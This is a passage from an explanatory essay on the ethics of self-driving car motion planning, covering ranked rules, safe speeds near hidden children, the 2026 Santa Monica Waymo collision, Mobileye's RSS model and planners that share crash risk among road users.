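A price can deal with that. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to share a weighted sum, so an engineer could put risk above the floor in the top rule, and travel time plus a price for the remaining risk in the bottom one. Suppose the price is 39 million seconds and a pedestrian steps out from the parked cars once in 5 million passes. The risk at both speeds is below the floor, so the top rule has no effect. At 50 km/h, the expected harm counts as about 8 seconds, more than the 4.8 seconds saved, so the car still drives at 30. If a pedestrian steps out once in 20 million passes, the harm counts as about 2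 seconds and the car drives at 50. The price decides cases where the risk is below the floor, but no amount of saved time can justify exceeding the floor when a safer option exists.

### Can a car calculate with ranked rules?

Most optimisation software improves a single number. Giving the top rule an enormous weight turns a ranking into such a number, but only approximately, as Penlington and colleagues explain. Whatever the weight, some difference in harm is small enough for a lower rule to outweigh it. At the official rate of 1.5 billion seconds per death, saving 4.8 seconds outweighs any difference in the risk of death smaller than about 1 in 310 million. When scores are continuous, no single number can represent a strict ranking exactly.

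A common alternative is to optimise for the rules one at a time. The software first finds the trajectory with the least harm, then improves how well it meets the second rule without doing any worse on the first, and continues down the list. This respects the ranking, but the software may settle too early on one way of avoiding a collision, such as staying behind a queue, when another would have been just as safe and made the lower rules easier to satisfy.

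Penlington and colleagues keep all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrink the weights of the lower-priority rules while the software searches. Those rules help steer the search towards a good region early on, and the top rule dominates later as their weights shrink.

Penlington and colleagues tested the new method in simulation on scenes recorded by Waymo, with five rules: avoiding collisions, staying on the correct side of the road, obeying the speed limit, arriving on time and keeping to the lane. It tied with the one-at-a-time method in 117 of 150 ordinary scenes. They judged the new method better in 13 of 15 versions of a scene where another car cuts in and brakes, mostly because it changed lanes where the other method stayed behind the queue.

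Across those 15 versions, though, the new method's mean violation of the collision rule was about 70 times higher than the other method's (0.0038 compared with 0.000056). The collision rule includes keeping a safe distance, so a violation needn't mean a crash. Penlington and colleagues also ignored differences below 0.001 when they compared the two methods. But avoiding harm is supposed to come first, so a method that gets past a queue by violating the collision rule more, even in a few cases, needs more work before it is used on a road.

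Xiao and colleagues' software first searches for a way to drive that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the lowest-priority rules, keeping the violation as small as it can, and searches again. It relaxes higher-priority rules only if that fails. When a pedestrian walks into the car's lane, for instance, the software can relax the minimum speed rule first and then, if the next lane is free, the rule about staying in lane.

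The same method can judge a drive afterwards. A trajectory fails if the software can find another the car could have driven that violates the rules less. This would give investigators a clearer standard than asking whether the car drove reasonably. However, the check uses information the car did not have at the time, namely how everyone in the scene went on to move. A car could therefore fail for hitting someone its sensors could not have detected in time.

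## How fast may a car pass a place where a child could be hidden?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked hard, so the dispute is about how fast the car was going before she appeared.

To be sure of not hitting a hidden child, a car must drive slowly enough to stop in the distance left when the child steps out. On a narrow street, that can mean slower than walking pace. The rules for self-driving cars give little guidance on how much caution is enough.

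### Santa Monica, 2026

The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and was heading north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo hit her near its right headlight, and since she had come from its left, she had almost made it across.

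The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB doesn't give an impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick reaction mattered a lot, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

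NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact.

Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary and gives no cause. Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation in November but did not report an outcome.

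### What Waymo's comparison leaves out

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, thinks Waymo's comparison follows the approach of NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with this model on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model driver prevented 10.

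Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON covers only what happens once a conflict has begun. Until then, the model driver does whatever the self-driving car did. If Waymo used a model like this for Santa Monica, the attentive human driver in that model also approached the girl at 17 mph.

Waymo's own figures are enough to estimate what a slower approach would have done. A car that brakes at a constant rate loses the same amount of speed squared over every metre. In the distance that took the Waymo from 17 mph to 6, it could therefore have stopped completely from

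√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

This assumes that the car was in the same place when the girl appeared and braked equally hard. The true figure is slightly higher, since a slower car also travels less far before its brakes engage. So at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the car would probably have stopped just short of her.

The same calculation for the attentive human gives √(17² − 14²), or about 9.6 mph, and the shorter reaction distance raises that above 10 mph. A human with the slower reactions in Waymo's model would not have hit her either if they had approached at 10 mph.

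Over a 50-metre stretch, driving at 15 mph instead of 17 takes 0.9 seconds longer. Driving at 10 mph takes 4.6 seconds longer.

This is why the moral choice is how fast to approach. Once a child is in the road, almost any sensible objective would make the car brake, and the outcome depends on physics and reaction time. Before that, slowing down makes every trip slightly longer to protect a child who usually isn't there. As in Tempe, a larger collision penalty doesn't help if the planner predicts no collision, and a planner that considers only detected objects won't predict one with a hidden child. Engineers have to program the planner to allow for the possibility that someone might be behind the van.

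### Should the car have slowed down?

Koopman argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child appearing from between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event, and that a careful and competent driver would allow for it before seeing anyone. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman made the related point that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Koopman also suggested that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

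In Waymo's defence, the car was already 8 mph below the speed limit. It may not have been driving cautiously, though, because it had recently turned at a junction with a stop sign and could still have been speeding up. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* says it is unclear whether the car should have been more careful.

Video could help settle this. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its footage, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has video from the car and a school camera, so its investigators should be able to judge how much warning there was.

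Waymo may now have a better tool for the comparison. In June 2026 it introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with the Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about a scene, copes with uncertainty and chooses between braking and swerving. Unlike NIEON, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo's announcement doesn't apply ReD to Santa Monica. If someone did, the result would depend on the probability the model assigned to a child stepping out.

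### The highest speed that allows a stop

Let d be the distance from the car to the place where a child could step into its path. Before the brakes engage, the car travels its speed v multiplied by the reaction time t. Braking at a rate a then takes another v²/2a. To stop in time, the car needs

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

For the earlier street of parked cars, where the pedestrian stepped out 12 metres ahead, the formula gives 9.9 metres a second, or 36 km/h.

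| Distance to the child | 0.5 s reaction, braking at 7 m/s² | 1 s reaction, braking at 6.5 m/s² | 1 s reaction, braking at 1 m/s² (ice or snow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 6 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 14 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 12 m | 36 km/h | 27 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h | 19 km/h |

When a van blocks the view, a sensor with a longer range doesn't raise these speeds, but a better-placed sensor can. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that a sensor on the roof may see over a small car with a flat bonnet, and that one at the front corner sees past a tall vehicle sooner than one behind the windscreen.

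A car that followed the formula literally would stop at every gap between parked vehicles, because d shrinks to zero as the car draws level with the gap, and the safe speed shrinks to zero with it.

A car doesn't always have to slow down for a place where a child could be hidden, because the child also needs time to get from there into the car's path. If the car will have passed by then, the child can't end up in front of it. Graubohm and colleagues therefore apply their speed limit only while the child could still get there first. The child might run into the side of the car, but slowing down can't rule that out, since people can run into the side of a stationary car.

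This leads to a simple limit for a car passing a whole row of gaps at a steady speed. Suppose a child needs T seconds to reach the car's path. In that time the car covers vT. If the child appears closer than that, the car gets past first. If the child appears further away, the car has to be able to stop, so its stopping distance must be no longer than vT. That works out as

v ≤ 2a(T − t)

For the quicker car in the table and a child walking at 1.6 metres a second, leaving 1 metre between the car and the parked vehicles makes T 0.625 seconds and the limit about 6 km/h. With 2 metres, T doubles and the limit rises to about 38 km/h. Here, an extra metre of room raises the limit far more than better brakes would. But if the child runs at 10 km/h, which even young children can do, the limit with 2 metres of room falls to about 11 km/h. If the child can reach the car's path before the car can react,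 no steady speed is slow enough.

### How slow is the most cautious car?

Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig simulated a car on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. Oncoming traffic forced it to pass three parked recreational vehicles with only 32.5 centimetres to spare. They ran the simulation with no allowance for hidden people, with moderate assumptions and with extreme ones. The moderate assumptions were a walking pedestrian, a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s². The extreme ones were a slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who sprint into the road.

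| | No allowance | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit calculated | None | 1.7 km/h | 0.02 km/h |
| Average speed past the vehicles | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 1.9 km/h |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even with the moderate assumptions, the car braked almost to a standstill at each parked vehicle, which the researchers call extremely uncomfortable. It could still have hit a child who ran, rode out on a bicycle or jumped from one of the vehicles, and winter roads can reduce braking deceleration to less than 1 m/s².

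At the previous section's value of 80 million seconds per collision, the moderate version is worth its 12.3-second delay if it prevents at least one collision in every 6.5 million trips down the street. The stretch is about 140 metres long, so that is one collision per 570,000 miles, or about five times the rate at which human drivers injure pedestrians in Waymo's cities. An average street probably isn't that dangerous, but a narrow one outside a school at drop-off time could be. The value of 80 million seconds is also somewhat high for this street, because it assumes an impact at 40 km/h.

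A calculation like this requires knowing how often people step out from hidden places, and Graubohm and colleagues say the same of any attempt to measure the remaining risk. That rate varies by street and by hour. A car that never slows for parked vans puts children at risk where they're common, but slowing to a crawl beside every van wastes a lot of time on streets with few children.

Graubohm's team thinks that developers shouldn't make this decision alone. If the public wants far fewer of these collisions without very slow traffic, cities could remove the hiding places, for example by moving parking away from the road. Otherwise, people would have to accept that some collisions will keep happening.

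### A formula for reasonable care

Human drivers face the same uncertainty, and the law requires them to take reasonable care not to injure others, an obligation called the duty of care. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to define that duty mathematically. All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, and they called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

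RSS starts from five common-sense rules. A car must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others haven't given it. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one.

The simplest case is one car following another. RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected. The car behind might be accelerating during its response time, and brakes only after that. The safe distance is the gap it needs to avoid a collision even then:

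safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ (rho) is the response time, and a is the greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

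Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is about 26 metres. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would grow to about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time, a, b and B, because these values determine how much caution the law requires.

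When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof that this works assumes the car starts at a safe distance. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, there is by definition still enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision, and the car ends up either at a safe distance or stationary. As long as the front car never brakes harder than B or reverses, the rear car can repeat this forever without hitting it.

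In a planner, the proper response acts as a hard constraint on acceleration and braking.

The Mobileye researchers preferred a proof to test driving because testing would take too many miles. They wanted a car to cause at most one death per billion hours of driving, and estimated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again whenever the planning software changed.

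### Pedestrians and hidden places in RSS

RSS assigns routes and priorities to pedestrians, as it does to cars. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. Someone standing in the road might set off in any direction, so a car has to be able to stay outside a circle around them. If the pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate, the circle has a radius of 50 centimetres.

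At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority and may assume the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out anyway while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the car is already too close when the pedestrian steps out, and it hits them, the car isn't responsible under RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start with the worst case, in which every spot the car can't see into contains somebody moving at any possible speed. They then let the car ignore cases they consider unreasonable, because otherwise it could hardly move. For example, a car pulling out past a building may assume that hidden traffic isn't going absurdly fast. They also let the car assume that a child behind a parked car won't run out into its path.

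According to Graubohm and colleagues, a later Mobileye document from 2018 is stricter. It clears a car of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden place only if the car stops accelerating once the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. Since people walk slowly, cars could have to drive below 10 km/h near parked cars. Graubohm's team finds this hard to reconcile with Mobileye's view that slowing down for every hidden place is too defensive.

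The two versions would probably lead to opposite conclusions about the Santa Monica collision. Under the 2017 version, the Waymo did not have to allow for someone running out from the queue, so it wasn't responsible if it braked properly once it detected the girl. Under the 2018 conditions, the car's average speed matters, and this was about 11.5 mph while it slowed from 17 mph to 6. The girl was moving quickly, but she is very unlikely to have averaged more than that in a few steps from between two vehicles, so the car would be responsible.

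### Does RSS measure safety or blame?

Graubohm and colleagues criticise RSS for being mainly a way to exclude responsibility, when safety depends on whether the remaining risk is reasonable. A car could follow every RSS rule and still hit children regularly, if children regularly did what the rules let the car ignore. Under RSS, the car would not be responsible for any of those crashes, and nothing in the formula would make it slow down on a street where they kept happening.

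The 2017 paper contains a partial reply. Any moving car has to rely on assumptions about other people, and in RSS these are at least written down where a regulator can change them. Beyond avoiding legal blame, a car under RSS has to make up for other people's mistakes when it can do so without causing another crash. Shalev-Shwartz's team also proves that if everyone on the road follows the rules, nobody collides.

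That proof is much more reassuring about drivers than about children. A driver can learn the rules and lose a licence for breaking them, but a nine-year-old getting out of a car at school may not be thinking about traffic. Graubohm and colleagues note that German law makes a similar distinction. Drivers there may trust only adults to obey traffic rules, and only if those adults show no clear signs of impaired judgement.

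RSS could make the same distinction. Near schools and playgrounds, a regulator could require cars to allow for a hidden child running out at a specified speed, rather than assume the child will stay put. The formula would then give a lower approach speed. But choosing the child's running speed is a decision about acceptable risk, which RSS leaves to the regulator.

### What does the law expect?

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats the duty of care as a standard for designing self-driving cars. A company must therefore decide what the duty means before any crash has happened, whereas a court judges one driver's speed afterwards. For example, the company has to settle how every car in its fleet will approach a line of stopped cars outside a school.

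Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a version of this standard into law. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

British courts already apply almost the same wording to human drivers, who are careless if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. A careful driver slows down outside a school even if the road looks clear. By that standard, a low injury rate across a fleet such as Waymo's wouldn't excuse careless driving on a particular street. Koopman likewise argues for judging each crash against what a careful human driver would have done.

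The United Nations also uses the competent and careful driver as a benchmark. Its Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads. Those roads are closed to pedestrians, so the regulation provides little guidance on hidden children. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it for a final vote.

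The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, call for "risk minimising behaviour" when a critical situation could be imminent, but Graubohm and colleagues found no guidance on what speed that implies. If a pedestrian crosses from a hidden place, the rules also require the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them, which the researchers think is physically impossible in some cases.

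A minimum speed reduction also sets no limit on the car's initial speed. Under a literal reading, a car that slowed from 50 km/h to 30 would meet the requirement, while one that slowed from 27 to 10, roughly as in Santa Monica, would fail it, even though the first car would hit the child with nine times as much energy per kilogram. A maximum impact speed would work better where children may be hidden, because a car can reliably meet it only by slowing down before it detects anyone.

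## Who should bear the risk that remains?

The people in a self-driving car should probably bear a little more of the remaining risk than they would if the car considered only their safety, because they chose the trip and its steel body protects them. In one set of simulations, planning software that considered everyone's risk caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as a version that considered only its passengers' risk, and only slightly more harm to the passengers. German and European rules allow risk to be shared this way, but forbid programming a car to value people differently by age or sex.

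### Whom should the car save?

Much of the early debate was about crashes in which somebody has to die. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about such crashes in a series of online surveys. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people who approved of such cars for others were much less keen to buy one themselves, and preferred a car that would protect them and their families.

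Rahwan and colleagues then built the Moral Machine, an online survey that showed people two outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which the car should choose. The cases varied in the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally. The survey had collected almost 40 million decisions when its results came out in 2018, according to the science news service Scimex. Respondents most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries.

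These answers depend partly on which options the survey offered. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that people had to choose between the two groups. When they added an option to treat both alike, most people chose it.

Many engineers and philosophers think dilemma cases are misleading because they leave out the many small choices a car makes before a crash becomes unavoidable. When a car has to choose between two victims, it is usually more useful to ask why it was driving so fast. Li and Okhrin worry that rare dilemmas draw attention away from ordinary decisions, such as how much distance to keep and when to yield, which together affect a street's safety much more.

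According to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a recent book that the public has to decide whom cars should save, whether it wants to or not. They have a point, because if nobody chooses a rule for crashes in which a car can't save everyone, the outcome will depend on whatever the software happens to do. But a rule for sharing out everyday risk also covers these rare cases. The European Commission's expert group on self-driving cars takes this view and treats a dilemma as the extreme end of risk management.

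### The lorry and the cyclist

The problem arises even in everyday driving, when there is no visible emergency. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping further from the lorry makes the car's passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger.

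Suppose, using invented figures, that a car close to the cyclist hits the cyclist 40 times in a billion passes and the lorry 10 times, while a car close to the lorry hits the cyclist 10 times and the lorry 40 times. A fleet that makes 100,000 such passes a day makes about 36 million a year. If its cars keep close to the cyclists, they will hit about three cyclists every two years. Keeping close to the lorries instead would reduce that to about one cyclist every three years, but the cars would hit more lorries.

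Nobody watching a single pass would notice anything wrong. Geisslinger found the same in simulations. A selfish planner and a fairer one produced trajectories that were hard to tell apart in any one scene, but the harm they did to cyclists and pedestrians differed greatly over thousands of scenes.

Carmakers have a reason to favour passengers, who are their customers and, as the 2016 surveys suggest, want a car that protects them. The cyclist has no say in which car comes past. The same problem arises when the passenger asks for the fastest trip to the airport, except that there the customer gains time rather than safety by putting someone else at risk.

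### How one planner shares out risk

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, discussed earlier, is the best-known attempt to write software that divides risk fairly. For each candidate trajectory over the next two seconds, it calculates the probability of a collision from a neural network's predictions of how other road users will move.

It then estimates the harm to each person involved:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

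Here Δv is the sudden change in that person's speed, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The constants differ for people inside and outside vehicles. H is roughly the probability of a serious injury, and at the same Δv it is higher for a pedestrian than for a driver. For each trajectory, the planner uses that person's highest risk at any moment in the two seconds.

Next, the planner sorts the candidates into four validity levels. From worst to best, these are candidates that are physically impossible, those with a predicted collision, those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner considers only the best level that contains any candidates.

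The limit can replace some hand-written rules. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtook because its cost function gave heavy weight to the time lost behind the scooter. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about overtaking. This worked only because the planner calculated two seconds ahead. With a one-second horizon, the car could start to overtake before its calculations included the danger.

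The planner then scores the valid candidates. The risk part of the score is where the ethics comes in:

risk cost = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B, the Bayes term, is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ (gamma).
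- J_R, the responsibility term, gives a discount on the risk of people who caused the danger themselves.

The w's are weights. The power γ keeps the maximin term from dominating the others, since harm is a number like 0.5, whereas risks are often below one in a million.

In the sum for the car between the lorry and the cyclist, hitting the lorry does a harm of 0.3 to the passenger, and hitting the cyclist does a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist. The example omits the lorry driver for brevity and uses a γ of 26. Nobody has broken a rule, so J_R is zero.

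| In billionths | Close to the cyclist | Close to the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| J_B (average) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| J_E (difference) | 17 | 7 |
| J_M (0.5 to the power 26) | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Risk cost with weights of ⅓ each | **14.5** | **10.1** |

A planner that minimised only the passenger's risk would compare just the 3 and the 12 in the first row and drive close to the cyclist. This planner moves towards the lorry, which quadruples the passenger's risk but lowers the average risk.

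The maximin term makes no difference here because the worst possible harm is the same in both columns. But if a slightly faster pass raised the harm to the cyclist from 0.5 to 0.55, the term would grow about twelvefold and decide almost any comparison on its own.

### Why use several principles?

Geisslinger's thesis gives a two-person example against each principle used alone.

| Principle | What it chooses | What it rejects |
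|---|---|---|
| Bayes | One person has a 50% chance of the worst harm (1.0), the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer the worst harm | One has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1, the other is safe |
| Maximin | Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of the worst harm |

The equality example is the most damning, because following that principle means choosing two certain catastrophes over one small chance of a bruise. The Bayes and maximin choices are at least defensible.

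Mixing the principles avoids these extremes only if the weights are right. With equal weights, the planner can lower its cost by endangering whoever is safest, even if nobody benefits. In the right-hand column above, the cyclist's risk is 5 and the passenger's is 12. If the cyclist's risk rose to 6 and the passenger's stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.5 but the difference would fall by 1, so the total cost would fall. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In this formula, it happens whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

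Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their first tests and said that society should decide the real weights. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey to try to find out what people want. Participants chose nine times between two ways of dividing probability and harm, without knowing which of the people involved they would be. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choose fairly when they don't know their own position.

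After excluding people who clicked through too fast, Geisslinger had 247 responses. The average weights were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, which is enough to avoid levelling down. For 81% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random clicking, so most people seem to reason in roughly these terms. But most participants were German and most were men, often in their twenties. Individual answers also varied so much that the average may describe few participants well.

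### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish version, which minimises only its own car's risk, and with a standard planner that has no risk term. The table gives the thesis results, which use the survey weights, with harm scores summed over all the simulated crashes.

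| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed principles | 9.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 15.2 |
| Selfish | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| Standard | 12.3 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 28.7 |
| Bayes only | 9.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| Equality only | 14.7 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 20.2 |
| Maximin only | 16.3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 27.9 |

The biggest improvement came from counting risk at all. Even the selfish planner did only a little over half as much harm as the standard one. Going from selfish to mixed principles barely changed the total harm, but moved some of it from people outside vehicles to people inside them. The self-driving car's passengers bore about 6% more harm, and people in other vehicles bore about a third more. The increase for people in other vehicles is harder to justify because they didn't choose to ride in the self-driving car, though they too have some protection.

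The table also gives little reason to prefer the mixture to the Bayes principle alone, which did about as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall. The maximin principle did almost as badly as ignoring risk, probably because it avoids severe but very unlikely crashes even when that means risking likelier ones. It's a little worrying that the survey gives maximin a third of the weight.

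Adding a risk limit helped more than adjusting the shares. With a limit of one in 100,000, the total for the mixed planner fell from 15.2 to 12.0. A limit ten times stricter brought it back up to 12.7. Geisslinger suspects that this rise is an artefact of the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and never react, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit by traffic that would have braked in reality.

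For the same reason, the simulations couldn't test the responsibility term. If the other vehicles can't brake or swerve, avoiding a collision is always up to the self-driving car. The planner also allows only for errors in predicting where people will go, not for failures to detect or recognise them, which were central in Tempe. Few of the simulated scenes ended in a crash, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

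### How much does fairness cost the passengers?

Two later projects also found that a car can protect others without giving up much. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, start from the observation that two road users in the same encounter can face different risks, for instance because a crash may hurt one of them much more or because they have different information. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the car has planned the move, but the other driver doesn't know it's coming. Earlier planners, including the one from Geisslinger and colleagues, estimate everyone's risk using only the car's own predictions.

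Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore gave the planner a second estimate, of how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. They tested three settings in 683 simulated scenarios at a T-junction, at a merge and on an American motorway. The egoistic car minimised its own risk, the altruistic car minimised the risk as others would see it, and the collective car minimised the average of the two.

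Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how predictable the car was to others. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be subtracted directly, but the overall risk was the same or lower. At the T-junction, for instance, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car let the vehicle pass first. Both cars covered about 52 metres on average in these scenarios, so the collective car was hardly any slower.

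The altruistic car did worst of the three overall. It put its own passengers in much more danger, while other people were often hardly safer than with the collective car. So pure self-sacrifice is a poor rule, even for someone who cares only about total harm.

The study has two important gaps. The other road users again don't react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain they are about the car. Its three settings also mostly involve cars dealing with other vehicles, so the percentages are weak evidence about pedestrians.

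Li and Okhrin's results do include pedestrians and cyclists. They trained a car by constrained reinforcement learning, the method described earlier that keeps harm below a limit. One version limited the risk to everybody, and another limited only the risk to the car. A standard version had no limit but had the usual penalties for collisions. They tested all three on 75 recorded traffic scenes that were not used in training.

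| Average risk at the strictest limit | To others | To the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |

At this limit, the ethical car was safer than the selfish one even for its own passengers. Li and Okhrin take this as a sign that considerate driving benefits everyone. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. The results varied a lot (the 0.071, for example, has a spread of 0.074), and at the loosest of their three limits the selfish car was safer for its own passengers than the ethical one (0.025 against 0.031). Their estimates of the risk to pedestrians and cyclists also rely on where those people actually went next, with some random error added. A car on the road can't know that in advance.

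As in Geisslinger's simulations, though, the selfish car was much safer for others than the standard one. This is because a collision harms both sides, so a car that avoids one to protect itself also protects the other driver.

This works much less well for pedestrians, because hitting one barely changes the car's speed and so puts its passengers at little risk. Selfish planning therefore strongly discourages collisions with lorries but only very weakly discourages collisions with pedestrians. The selfish and mixed planners also differed most for pedestrians, by a factor of more than two.

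### Do the principles belong together?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which the same journal had published. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles directly conflict in certain situations. There seems to be no published reply.

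The complaint about context applies well to the maximin principle. Rawls used the principle to argue about the basic institutions of a society, for people who can't assign probabilities to the positions they will hold in it. A planner choosing between two positions in a lane does have probabilities, but the maximin term leaves them out. The maximin-only planner's poor results suggest that this omission matters in practice too.

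A weighted sum resolves every conflict between the principles using weights that somebody has to choose, and small changes in those weights can change what the car does. The conflicts themselves are less of a problem. Geisslinger's own examples are built on them, and people who care about both total harm and fairness face them all the time.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) give a good example of this in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, though they use a different scoring method. A car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. The researchers score four trajectories for the car from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver doesn't want to wait, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long.

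With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last, an order few cyclists would call fair. Changing the weights changed which option ranked first. Suryana and colleagues see this as a strength because their method makes the trade-off visible. It does, but it also shows that a score can include the cyclist's interests and still rank squeezing past first.

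For this reason it seems unwise to let each owner choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave open whether countries, cultures or even individuals should have their own settings. A country can include its cyclists in the debate, but an owner who gives passengers more weight is deciding alone how much danger to put other people in.

### Should a pedestrian who breaks a rule count for less?

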